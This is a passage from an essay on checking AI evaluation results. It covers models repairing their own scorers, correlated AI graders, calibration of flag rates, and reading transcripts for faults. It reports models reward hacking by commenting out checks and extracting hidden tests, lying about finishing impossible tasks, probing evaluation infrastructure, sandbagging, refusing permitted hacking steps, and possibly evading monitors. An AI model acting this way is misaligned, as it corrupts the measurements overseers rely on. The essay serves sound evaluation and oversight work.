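The scorer repair deserves particular attention because the model under test carried it out. PROV allows the same thing to be both an entity and an agent, so the record can show this directly:

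```
agent(checkpoint-7)
activity(repair)
used(repair, scorer-v10, -)
wasAssociatedWith(repair, checkpoint-7, -)
wasGeneratedBy(scorer-v11, repair, -)
```

A script can then trace everything used in testing and scoring, and raise an alert if the tested model was involved in any of it. The script should also check for closely related models, since engineers tend to use the newest checkpoint.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

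In a similar case, Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems. They worked through Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, published in February 2026, and acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the software that measures its capabilities. It was also concerned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

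Anthropic judged that the risk from Opus 4.6 was not significant. It thought models trained under its current practices were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. It said it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations. The passage gives no details of the monitoring or mitigations, and it doesn't identify the tests the model repaired or anyone who reviewed the changes.

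thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who gave Anthropic credit for publishing this but argued that transparency is "not a substitute for oversight". Wildeford wanted independent evaluators with real authority. The blogger's own complaint was that Claude models had done most of the evaluating, with little or no human supervision. That is too strong for at least one important decision. Anthropic ruled out its higher threshold for automated AI research mainly on the basis of qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job. (Sixteen employees of the developer are not an independent panel either.)

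A more serious objection is that the reasoning is circular. Anthropic was comfortable letting the model work on the tests partly because the model had shown no problems on them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that a model has dangerous goals is 2% before any testing, and that sound tests would reveal such goals 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 0.4%. If a model with dangerous goals had a 50% chance of disabling the tests, a clean result would lower the chance of dangerous goals only to about 1.2%. If the model could always disable them, the chance would stay at 2%. So a clean result is still some evidence that the model lacks dangerous goals, as long as the model could not reliably have interfered, but most of the reassurance may have to come from the low initial estimate.

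Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, published a few days after the system card, addresses both parts. Its starting estimate draws on experience with earlier models, on what training rewards, and on the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned models for research. The report also argues that Opus 4.6 was unable to undermine its alignment assessment, in part because its reliability on complex tasks was limited. That may well have been true in February 2026, but the argument weakens as models become more capable.

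METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But the reviewers had reservations about several of the supporting claims and suspected that some behaviours of the kind they discussed had gone undetected. They recommended investigating evaluation awareness and misaligned reasoning that a model obscures in more depth.

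Careless repairs are probably a more common problem than sabotage. Suppose scorer 10 in the invented test had stopped with an error on 12 transcripts whose answers contained tables, and the model had succeeded in all 12 runs. A hurried repair might catch the error and record each of those runs as a failure. The test would then show 78 passes in 200, or 39%, and the model would appear to be below the threshold. An engineer reading the new code could easily approve it because it stops the crashes. If she ran both versions of the scorer on the saved transcripts, she would get a list of 12 runs to check, whether the mistake was careless or deliberate.

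### Older models judging newer ones

Anthropic gave much of the judging of Claude Opus 4.8 to other Claude models, according to its system card. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised the new model's training transcripts to help screen them for worrying behaviour. It also scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model and a variant of Opus 4.7 without harmlessness training as investigators in an automated audit of around 2,600 sessions.

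Using a predecessor as the judge removes the most direct conflict, since the model under test no longer grades its own work. But the two models are still closely related, and Anthropic acknowledged in the card that the scores may inherit Opus 4.7's biases. It checked for one of these, self-preference, by testing whether the judge scored work more favourably when a label attributed it to Claude. A judge could pass this check and still share the tested model's mistakes, because it can make the same mistakes however the work is labelled.

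AI reviewers can also notice things that people have missed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the Opus 4.8 card and access to internal discussions about it. The model found the assessment mostly accurate but suggested improvements, including confirming that a claim about late training was true of the checkpoint Anthropic was shipping. A good provenance record would have let someone check this quickly.

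### Two graders, one mistake

Suppose the developer uses a second AI grader to check the 45%, and the two graders agree on most runs. Their agreement is less reassuring if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Let each grader give the wrong verdict 10% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong about the same run is 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this gives:

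| Correlation of errors | How often the graders agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 90.0% |

As the correlation between graders' errors rises, the graders agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The pair with 82% agreement is a better check than the pair with 91%, though a developer might prefer the higher figure. Adding more graders of the same kind helps only a little. If every pair in a panel of five has an error correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores reduces the error variance only about as much as 1.7 independent graders would.

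Models in one family are likely to make correlated errors because they usually learn from overlapping data and similar feedback. The model under test belongs to the same family, so if the whole family has learned a wrong figure, the tested model will use it and both graders will mark the answer correct.

The developer can use labels from outside the family to measure the correlation between the graders' errors. Suppose people label 300 transcripts, and each grader disagrees with them on 30. If the errors were independent, the graders would share about three of them. If they share 16 or 17, the correlation is about 0.5. A grader from another developer will probably have less in common with the tested model, but it won't be fully independent, since developers train on much of the same public text. Where a task allows it, a scorer written in ordinary code is a better second check because it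 tends to fail in different ways.

### Correcting a flagged share

Comparing a grader with human labels is called calibration. The share of verdicts that match, such as the 89.7% that *DailySafe* reported for its grader, can mislead. If only 30 of 300 conversations were unsafe, a grader that called everything safe would match the human labels 90% of the time but miss all 30 unsafe conversations.

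Two separate rates avoid this problem. Sensitivity is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of transcripts without it that the grader leaves unflagged. If the true rate of the behaviour is p, then the flagged share q consists of correct flags and false ones:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

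p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It works only if the grader does better than chance, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

In another invented example, a grader looks through 2,000 transcripts for false claims to have finished a task and flags 6% of them, or 120. Its sensitivity is 0.80. The result then depends heavily on its specificity:

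| | Specificity 0.97 | Specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected rate | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Transcripts with a false claim | 78 | 27 |
| Correct flags | 62 | 21 |
| False flags | 58 | 99 |

At a specificity of 0.97, about half the flags are false. If specificity is 0.95 instead, the corrected rate drops by two thirds. Small changes in specificity matter this much because nearly all the transcripts are clean, and even a low error rate among them produces many false flags. At 0.94, every flag could be false. Below 0.94, the formula gives a negative rate, which suggests the calibration doesn't suit these transcripts.

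A developer therefore needs to know the specificity quite precisely. If the calibration set contains m₁ transcripts with the behaviour and m₀ without it, and the grader has judged n transcripts, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[ q(1 − q)/n + p² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ ] / (sens + spec − 1)

With 100 labelled transcripts that contain a false claim and 1,000 clean ones, the 3.9% estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point and a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 6%. With only 100 clean transcripts, the standard error is 2.2 points and the interval includes zero. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go into clean transcripts.

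For a single batch, people can also estimate the rate directly from labels:

1. Before anyone labels, the team fixes the grader's model, prompt and settings and writes down what counts as a false claim.
2. The team samples flagged and unflagged transcripts separately. Here it takes all 120 flagged ones and a random 400 of the 1,880 others.
3. Two people label each transcript without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's. A third settles disagreements.
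4. Suppose they confirm 62 flags and find three false claims among the 400. Scaled up to 1,880, the three become about 14, so the batch has about 76 false claims, or 3.8%. The grader's sensitivity is then 62/76, or 0.82, and its specificity is 0.97.

This takes 520 transcripts instead of 2,000. The main uncertainty comes from the three missed cases, because a count that small could easily have been one or eight. Allowing for that, the rate is between about 3% and 5%.

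Without the 400 unflagged transcripts, the team would not know what the grader was missing. Monitoring has the same problem. Anthropic has an automated system that looks for problems in the work of its own AI agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flag rate at one to two transcripts per 1,000. At that rate, at least half the flags would be false even with a specificity of 99.9%. People can check whether the highest-priority flags are real by reviewing the 50 cases, but to estimate the misses they would have to sample transcripts that the system did not flag.

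The same correction works for a pass rate if passes are counted instead of flags. If Model C has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the invented 45% pass rate becomes 47.1%. If its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.88, the rate becomes 39.8%. Either grader would match human labels on more than 90% of runs, but the first corrected rate is above the threshold and the second is just below it.

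### When the calibration stops applying

A grader's sensitivity and specificity apply to a certain kind of transcript, and a new model may write quite different ones. Suppose the invented grader also flags 6% of the next model's transcripts, so the dashboard shows no change. The true rate could still have fallen or risen substantially. If the new model writes long, heavily qualified reports that the grader mistakes for false claims, specificity may have fallen to 0.95, which would put the true rate at 1.3%. If the new model's false claims are more subtle, sensitivity may have fallen to 0.50 while specificity stayed at 0.97, which would put the true rate at 6.4%.

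The developer should therefore repeat the calibration when the tested model, the task set, the grader or the grader's prompt changes. The team can reuse a fixed set of labelled transcripts to test a new grader without labelling more. But to check whether an old grader still works on a new model, people have to label some of the new model's transcripts.

Human labels are also limited, because people can judge only what the transcript contains. The Opus 4.8 system card reports that in around 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated in its visible reasoning about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations and found signs of reasoning about how to exploit a grader in around 0.5% of sampled episodes. The two figures are only loosely comparable, since the higher one depends on the prompt and includes cases that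 Anthropic considers benign. But if even part of the difference is real, an AI grader could match the human labels perfectly and still miss some of this reasoning.

### Claude's rating of Claude's work

Anthropic has also used its models to measure how much of the company's research is now done by AI, which is less concrete than a pass rate. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, presents several figures on this, including one from a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while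 a person supervises.

Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal work records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today notes that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

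The rise is too large for a constant error rate to explain. If the rater had wrongly promoted 10% of lower-level work to AL4 in both months, February's figure would have been around 10% instead of less than 1%. The rater could still have made more mistakes in August, because at least 64% of the work was then rated AL3, just below AL4, and distinguishing close direction from supervision takes judgement. If the rater had promoted one in ten AL3 tasks by mistake, about seven of the 26 points would be errors. The true figure would then be about 19%, still a steep rise from February.

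The records could also mislead an accurate rater. People don't write down most of their thinking, while agents leave long logs, so Claude might appear to have led a task even if a researcher spent a week deciding what to try. The records could also understate an agent's role, for instance if staff report its work as their own on Slack.

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor metrics such as this one. They could start by asking researchers to rate a random sample of their own August tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and then compare the two sets of ratings. How much of the comparison they could publish would matter. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at the company, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at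 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

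## Reading the runs before accepting the score

A grader that accurately compares the model's answer with the correct one will still pass a run in which the model found the solution in a forgotten file instead of solving the task. Usually only the transcript shows the difference, so someone has to read the transcripts before the hypothetical 45% score can count as evidence of a dangerous capability. The findings may move the score across the threshold, so the developer needs to decide in advance how each kind of finding will count.

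### Faults that raise or lower a score

OpenAI asks evaluators to check for reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken problems and sandbagging in every assessment. Contamination means the model saw the answer in training or can find it during the test. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. The table also includes evaluation awareness, which can change what a model does even if it isn't trying to score badly.

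| Fault | What a reader may see in the transcript | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model disables a check, writes code that fits only the test cases, or gets the required effect by another route | Too high |
| Leaked answer | It downloads a published solution, opens a leftover file, or answers correctly with no work behind the answer | Too high |
| Refusal | It declines, drifts to something else, or stops halfway | Too low |
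| Broken task | Files are missing, tools return errors, or the scorer rejects correct work | Usually too low, but too high if the fault opens a shortcut |
| Deliberate underperformance | Correct working leads to a wrong answer, or the model reasons about what a high score would bring | Too low |
| Evaluation awareness | The model remarks that the situation looks like a test | Either way, though tests of behaviour tend to look too good |

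CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old evaluation logs for passes of the first two kinds. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular software flaw to make a server hang. Instead, it sent the server endless random data. The scorer checked only whether the server still responded, so it recorded a pass. In another task, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, but it commented out the check instead. GPT-5 solved three hacking challenges by finding the hidden string, or a walkthrough, online.

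Attempts were much more common than successes. Every model that CAISI tested on those hacking challenges tried at least once to guess the hidden string, and none guessed correctly. A reader has to record whether a pass depended on a shortcut, because a model that tried a shortcut without success and then solved the task properly has still shown the capability.

Broken tasks can waste runs and lead models to act outside the test environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes a cyber test that the institute accidentally misconfigured so that nobody could solve it. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Testers can also include a few impossible tasks on purpose and keep them out of the score, because any recorded pass on one points to a loophole or a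 faulty scorer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card reports that when Apollo Research tested the model, it lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. A grader that relied on the model's own account would have counted those samples as passes.

### A checking procedure

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, set out a general method for analysing logs. They work at AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations. Adapted to the invented evaluation, and combined with what CAISI and METR do, it might run as follows:

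1. Before the first run, the engineer writes down what the model may and may not do, and how each fault in the table will change the score. The permitted methods also go into the prompt.
2. After the last run, she sorts the transcripts by facts that need no judgement, such as length, error messages and runs that hit the token limit. Successes with suspiciously few steps go near the top of the pile, as do cases where the model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.
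3. She reads some passes and some failures from start to finish.
4. An AI scanner goes through all 212 transcripts, including the 12 crashes. It gets the intended solution and the original score, and has to cite the message behind every flag.
5. Two people read each flagged run and a random sample of the others, without seeing the scanner's verdict.
6. They mark each run as sound, an illegitimate pass, an invalid failure or unclear, and note the deciding message. A script recalculates the score, and the record keeps the old score next to the new one.

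Prompts need to state carefully which methods are allowed. CAISI had told models not to look up further details about a software flaw, although human researchers would normally download the software's source code and study it. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the new prompt allows models to download the source code, forbids looking up analyses of the flaw, and warns that a model fails if it achieves the required effect without using that flaw. Clearer instructions also reduced false alarms from the scanner. CAISI found it useful to start with an "overzealous" version of the scanner, for example one that flagged every solution that differed from the expected one. People can dismiss a false alarm, but they may never see a run that the scanner didn't flag.

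Reading by hand comes before scanning because people often don't know what to scan for. In Dubois and colleagues' worked example, models did unexpectedly badly on hacking challenges, and the transcripts showed some of them declining key steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. The researchers then built an AI scanner that sorted runs into four categories: no refusal, initial refusal followed by real progress, avoiding the task without saying so, and persistent refusal with no attempt. Runs in the last category provide almost no evidence about capability. The scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it, until the researchers changed the prompt.

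Readers should give more weight to what the model did than to how it explained its actions. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their visible reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7, which determines how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the cheating action.

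A transcript of several million tokens is too long for anyone to read in full. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that summarizes the agent's activities in a run and links to the source passages. Language models do much of the labelling, so the summary can be wrong, but a reader can check the linked passages before accepting an important pass. Transcripts can also expose faults in the tasks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that searches for matching text, which an agent might defeat by listing every possible answer. If no agent happens to try this, the transcripts won't reveal the flaw, so somebody should also inspect the scorer's code.

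### Two time horizons from METR

METR has published results that changed greatly once people had read the runs. Its main measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them, gives the model six attempts at each task, and fits a curve to the results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

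P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. At t = h the formula gives one half. A six-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model itself usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

Before fitting the curve, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for reward hacking. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide the final scores. For GPT-5.4, the initial time horizon estimate was roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

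With GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, review did not settle the matter. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with such runs:

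| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is unreliable because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Discarding the cheating left no data for several long tasks, which are the ones that show where a strong model starts to fail. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work. The figure of 11.3 hours looks the most reasonable, but it depends on METR having caught the cheating. It also treats the model as unable to do any task on which it cheated, even though the model may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly.

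METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That seems fair, but a provenance record should link the conclusion to that evidence, not to the 11.3 hours. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so another harness might have produced fewer doubtful runs. The problem extends beyond one model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks.

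### Rescoring the invented result

Suppose two people read all 90 passes in the invented evaluation and find 14 illegitimate ones. In nine, the model used a solution file that an earlier run had left behind. In the other five, it satisfied the scorer without doing the task. The pass rate now depends on the counting rule:

| Treatment of the 14 runs | Calculation | Pass rate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
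| Leave them in | 90 / 200 | 45% | The model could have solved all 14 properly, or the same shortcuts exist in real life |
| Discard them | 76 / 186 | 40.9% | It would have solved them as often as the other tasks |
| Count them as failures | 76 / 200 | 38% | It could not have solved any of them |

Two of the rules put the model above the 40% threshold and one puts it below. Leaving the runs in is hard to defend if the model used a leftover solution file, since no attacker would have one. It is easier to defend if the model took down a server by an unintended method that would also work on a real server. Discarding the runs may leave an easier test, because models may be more likely to cheat on tasks they can't solve. Counting the runs as failures avoids that problem but probably understates the capability. CAISI suggests that evaluators may discard the samples when violations are rare, and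 have the scorer mark them as failures when violations are common. In this case, whether evaluators consider 14 in 200 rare would decide which safeguards the model gets.

If the team can repair the tasks, it should do so and run them again. Anthropic did this with the 11 leaked BrowseComp problems, and the model still answered eight correctly. The hypothetical model needs to solve four of its 14 tasks to reach the threshold. At the same rate, it would solve about ten, for a total of 86 passes, or 43%.

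The developer should put its rule in the registered plan, because once it has seen the three percentages it can find a reasonable argument for any of them. For example, the plan could say: "If a pass depended on a leak or loophole, repair the task and rerun it once. If repair is impossible, calculate the score twice, counting the run first as a pass and then as a failure. If the two scores fall on different sides of 40%, treat the threshold as met." This rule leans towards caution, as a danger threshold should. For a claim that the new model is better at ordinary office work, the developer might sensibly count every doubtful pass as a failure.

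### When the model suspects a test

Deliberate underperformance matters a great deal at 38%, because a few intentional failures could be all that keeps the model below the threshold. At 45%, it would only have strengthened the case for safeguards. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 would sometimes underperform to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

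GPT-5.5 did not deliberately underperform in Apollo's test, though it showed moderate or stronger suspicion of an alignment test in 52% of the samples that gave it an incentive to fail. OpenAI's system card also reports that the model scored 99.6% when it had an incentive to score below 50%, and 100% on two related question sets with or without an incentive to fail. In some samples, it explicitly called the task a "sandbagging/deception eval".

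GPT-5.5 may have scored 99.6% because it does not underperform on purpose, or because it recognised the test and behaved well but would underperform if it believed the threat. Both explanations predict correct answers in samples where the model suspected a test, so those samples don't help distinguish them. The other 48%, where it showed no clear signs of suspicion, are more informative. If the model had not suspected a test in any of those samples, and failed on purpose whenever it did not suspect one, its score would have been far below 99.6%. The second, more worrying explanation therefore holds only if the model suspected a test nearly every time but showed clear signs of it in only about half the samples.

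A model can be aware of a test without writing so. For this reason, when Apollo Research (2025) found Claude 3.7 mentioning evaluation in up to 33% of samples in one version of a sandbagging test, it called the figure a lower bound. The cue was also the same kind throughout. Samples with the incentive often made GPT-5.5 suspicious, while samples without it never made the model even moderately suspicious. The result is still some evidence against sandbagging, but much weaker evidence than 99.6% suggests. It is also hard to infer a trend from the result. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not underperform on any of Apollo's tasks of this type, but across all of Apollo's samples it also showed more awareness (22.1%) than early versions of GPT-5.4 (17.3%) and GPT-5.3 Codex (11.7%).

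Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence than reading the runs alone. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. A model that recognises a test can therefore look safer than it is. The effect on a score isn't always predictable, however. Forkast reports that in about 70% of the samples where GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, it was completely wrong about what the test measured.

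No counting rule can correct a run for the model's awareness of being tested, because nobody knows what the model would otherwise have done. Readers can tag such runs and report the pass rate with and without them, though a difference might only mean that strange-looking tasks are also harder. Sometimes they can remove the cause of the awareness. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in the AgentHarm benchmark contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later.

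### How many transcripts to read

Suppose a share p of a large set of transcripts is faulty. A random sample of n will contain no faulty transcripts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 clean transcripts, the true share of faults could still be as high as about 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean transcripts.

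Five per cent of the 200 hypothetical runs is ten, which is the whole margin between the 90 passes and the 80 that the threshold requires. The exact bound is a little lower, at eight runs, because 60 is a sizeable part of 200. Readers can do better with the same effort by sampling only from the 90 passes, since illegitimate passes can occur only there. If a random 60 of those are clean, at most two of the remaining 30 are likely to be faulty. Losing two passes would leave the rate at 44%.

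Small samples often miss rare faults. CAISI found that on five of 498 software tasks, o4-mini passed the tests with changes that clearly did not fix the problem. A random sample of 60 of the 498 runs would miss all five slightly more than half the time.

They can also leave a decision open. If the readers had read a sample of 30 of the 90 passes and found five illegitimate, the total number of illegitimate passes could plausibly have been anything from about seven to 28. Eleven would be enough to bring the rate below 40%, so they would have had to read more of the passes.

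For a result near a threshold, it makes more sense to read every run that could change the decision. With 90 passes and a threshold of 80, the readers check passes until they have confirmed 80, after which any remaining passes can't change the decision. In the invented case they confirm only 76, so the 110 failures could change the decision, because four wrongly failed runs would bring the total back to 80. The readers would start with refusals, tool errors and runs that used up their budget, and then read the rest.

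Reading the runs that bear on a decision settles that decision, but it doesn't show how common faults are elsewhere, because the readers chose those runs for their importance. A random sample helps show how common faults are, and it can reveal ones nobody thought to look for. A developer could read every run that bears on a threshold and add, say, 30 random transcripts from each evaluation with a score far from any threshold. If the same fault keeps appearing in the random samples, other scores need checking too.

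Some faults leave no trace in the transcript. If the model learned an answer in training, for example, the transcript may show only a quick and correct solution. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and testing whether the model can reproduce details of a task before it attempts the task.

### Checking only the unwelcome results

Looking for faults only behind inconvenient scores can heavily bias the results. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 42%, and faults push half of its evaluations up to 46% and the other half down to 38%. Scores above 40% require extra safeguards, so a team that wants to avoid them investigates every score above that threshold. It finds the faults behind each 46% and correctly changes the score to 42%, but leaves every 38% alone. Half of the evaluations still put the model on the wrong side of the threshold, even though every correction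 was right.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, even an honest search for cheating has this bias, because removing illegitimate passes can only lower the score. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability evaluations to make sure that cheating has not inflated the scores. This is good practice, but a check for inflation won't find correct work that a faulty scorer marked as failed. Suppose the scorer rejected correct work in eight of the failed runs in the invented example. Checking only the passes gives 76 out of 200, or 38%, while checking the failures as well gives 84, or 42%.

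The runs behind welcome results deserve the same reading. When Anthropic tried to make its tests for misaligned behaviour more realistic, several models took fewer unprompted actions. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had probably missed or ignored the planted opportunities to misbehave, because the changes had moved them later in each run and surrounded them with mundane content. Without that reading, someone could have reported the drop as good news about the models.

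Several habits reduce the bias:

- The plan fixes how many transcripts people will read and which ones, whatever the score turns out to be.
- Readers get passes and failures mixed together, with the scores removed, and don't know the running total. Dubois and colleagues also advise against letting raters know which result the researcher expects.
- If a surprising score leads to extra reading, the team reads as many transcripts from the result it is comparing with. A harness fault that flatters the new model may have held back the old one.
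- The record lists every investigation, what prompted it and what it found, including those that found nothing. A reader who sees twelve investigations of high scores and none of low ones will know how to take the average.

Blinding is never complete, since a transcript often makes it obvious whether the model succeeded. The fixed reading plan probably helps more and is easier to check.

Reading the runs also matters when a new model appears to cheat less than its predecessor. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught and reported the misbehavior. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection.

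## Results that are also used to steer training

The developer in the invented example also has an honesty test. It puts the model in 225 situations that tempt it to misreport its work, and company policy requires honest behaviour in at least 92% of them before release. An early checkpoint scores 71%. The team reads the failures, adds training data and tests again, and after three months a checkpoint scores 94%.

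That 94% is weaker evidence than the same score on a test the team had never looked at. The value of a pass depends on how much more likely an honest model is to pass than a dishonest one. If an honest model passes an untouched test 95% of the time and a dishonest one 10%, a developer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should be about 90% confident of honesty after a pass. Three months of training towards the test might raise those pass rates to 99% and 70%, and a pass would then justify only about 59% confidence. The team should still keep running the test, because a failure would be more informative than before. A dishonest model would be 30 times as likely to fail as an honest one, up from 18 times.

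### How a test gets into a model

Training on the test items is the most direct way to compromise a result, because a high score may then only measure memory. This can happen unintentionally, since published questions end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks and reports that some base models (models before the later training that turns them into assistants) could reproduce whole test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving those items no credit lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. A developer that builds on a public base model may therefore start with a model that was trained on the test items, even if the developer never used them.

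*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained GPT-2, a small and by then very old model, on test material. The model then scored well on parts of HELM Lite, a public leaderboard. When the researchers trained it on nine of the leaderboard's scenarios and tested it on the one they had left out, they found no meaningful generalisation. The experiment shows that a leaderboard position can mean little, but not how often developers train on test material.

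A developer can also keep every test item out of training and still choose among checkpoints by their test scores. The model learns nothing from the test in that case, but the developer tends to pick a checkpoint that scored well partly by chance, so its score is biased upward. The size of this bias is fairly easy to calculate.

Repeated fixing is harder to quantify. Suppose the honesty team finds that the model claimed to have run a program it never ran. The team could train the model to report all its work accurately, or add 50 training examples about running programs. Either would raise the score on that situation, but only the first would also help with a false claim about reading a document. The team can't tell from the score which one it has achieved.

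### The best of 20 checkpoints

Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally honest, each with a true score of 90%. Over 225 independent situations, each measured score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 225), or 2 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or about 93.7%, and the extra 3.7 points are due to luck. Any one checkpoint has about a one in six chance of reaching the required 92%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 97%.

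| Checkpoints compared | Average overstatement by the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

Comparing fewer checkpoints helps only slowly. Four times as many situations would halve every figure in the table.

Real checkpoints differ from this example in two ways. First, they are usually tested on the same situations, so they share part of their error, which shifts all the scores equally and doesn't affect which is highest. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, the overstatement falls from 3.7 to about 2.6 points. Second, checkpoints vary in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the measurement error, and errors are again independent, the highest-scoring checkpoint is on average 2.6 points better than a typical one, and its score overstates its quality by another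 2.6 points.

So the team is right to keep the winner, but should measure it again on new situations before quoting a score. Repeating the old 225 would remove the luck of individual runs, but the winner may also have been lucky in which situations the test contained.

The same bias can be useful when the score measures danger. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots (checkpoints), including some without harmlessness training. Some did better on chemical and biological weapons tests, others on cyber or autonomy tests. The company included all their scores in its capability assessment, and many of its dangerous-capability evaluations measured whichever snapshot scored highest. Luck then exaggerates the danger, so the likely mistake is adding a safeguard the model didn't need. If the company reported the best honesty score from any snapshot, luck would make the model look safer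 than it is.

A score that is the maximum across several snapshots still needs to be labeled as a maximum. If 20 snapshots in the invented dangerous-capability test all had a true pass rate of 38.5%, the highest of their scores over 200 runs each would average about 45%. The developer could reasonably add safeguards based on that score, but the next model's team could not use it as the baseline for a single checkpoint.

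### Testing until the suite passes

The writer nostalgebraist made a broader argument about Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, released in May 2025. The card describes running the same evaluations on many snapshots and using the results to guide training. nostalgebraist inferred an unstated stopping rule: continue until a snapshot passes enough of the suite, then release it. Such a rule guarantees that the released model passes, whatever the model is like. It could pass because it recognised the tests and behaved well in order to get released, or because it had learned good behaviour only for cases like those in the suite.

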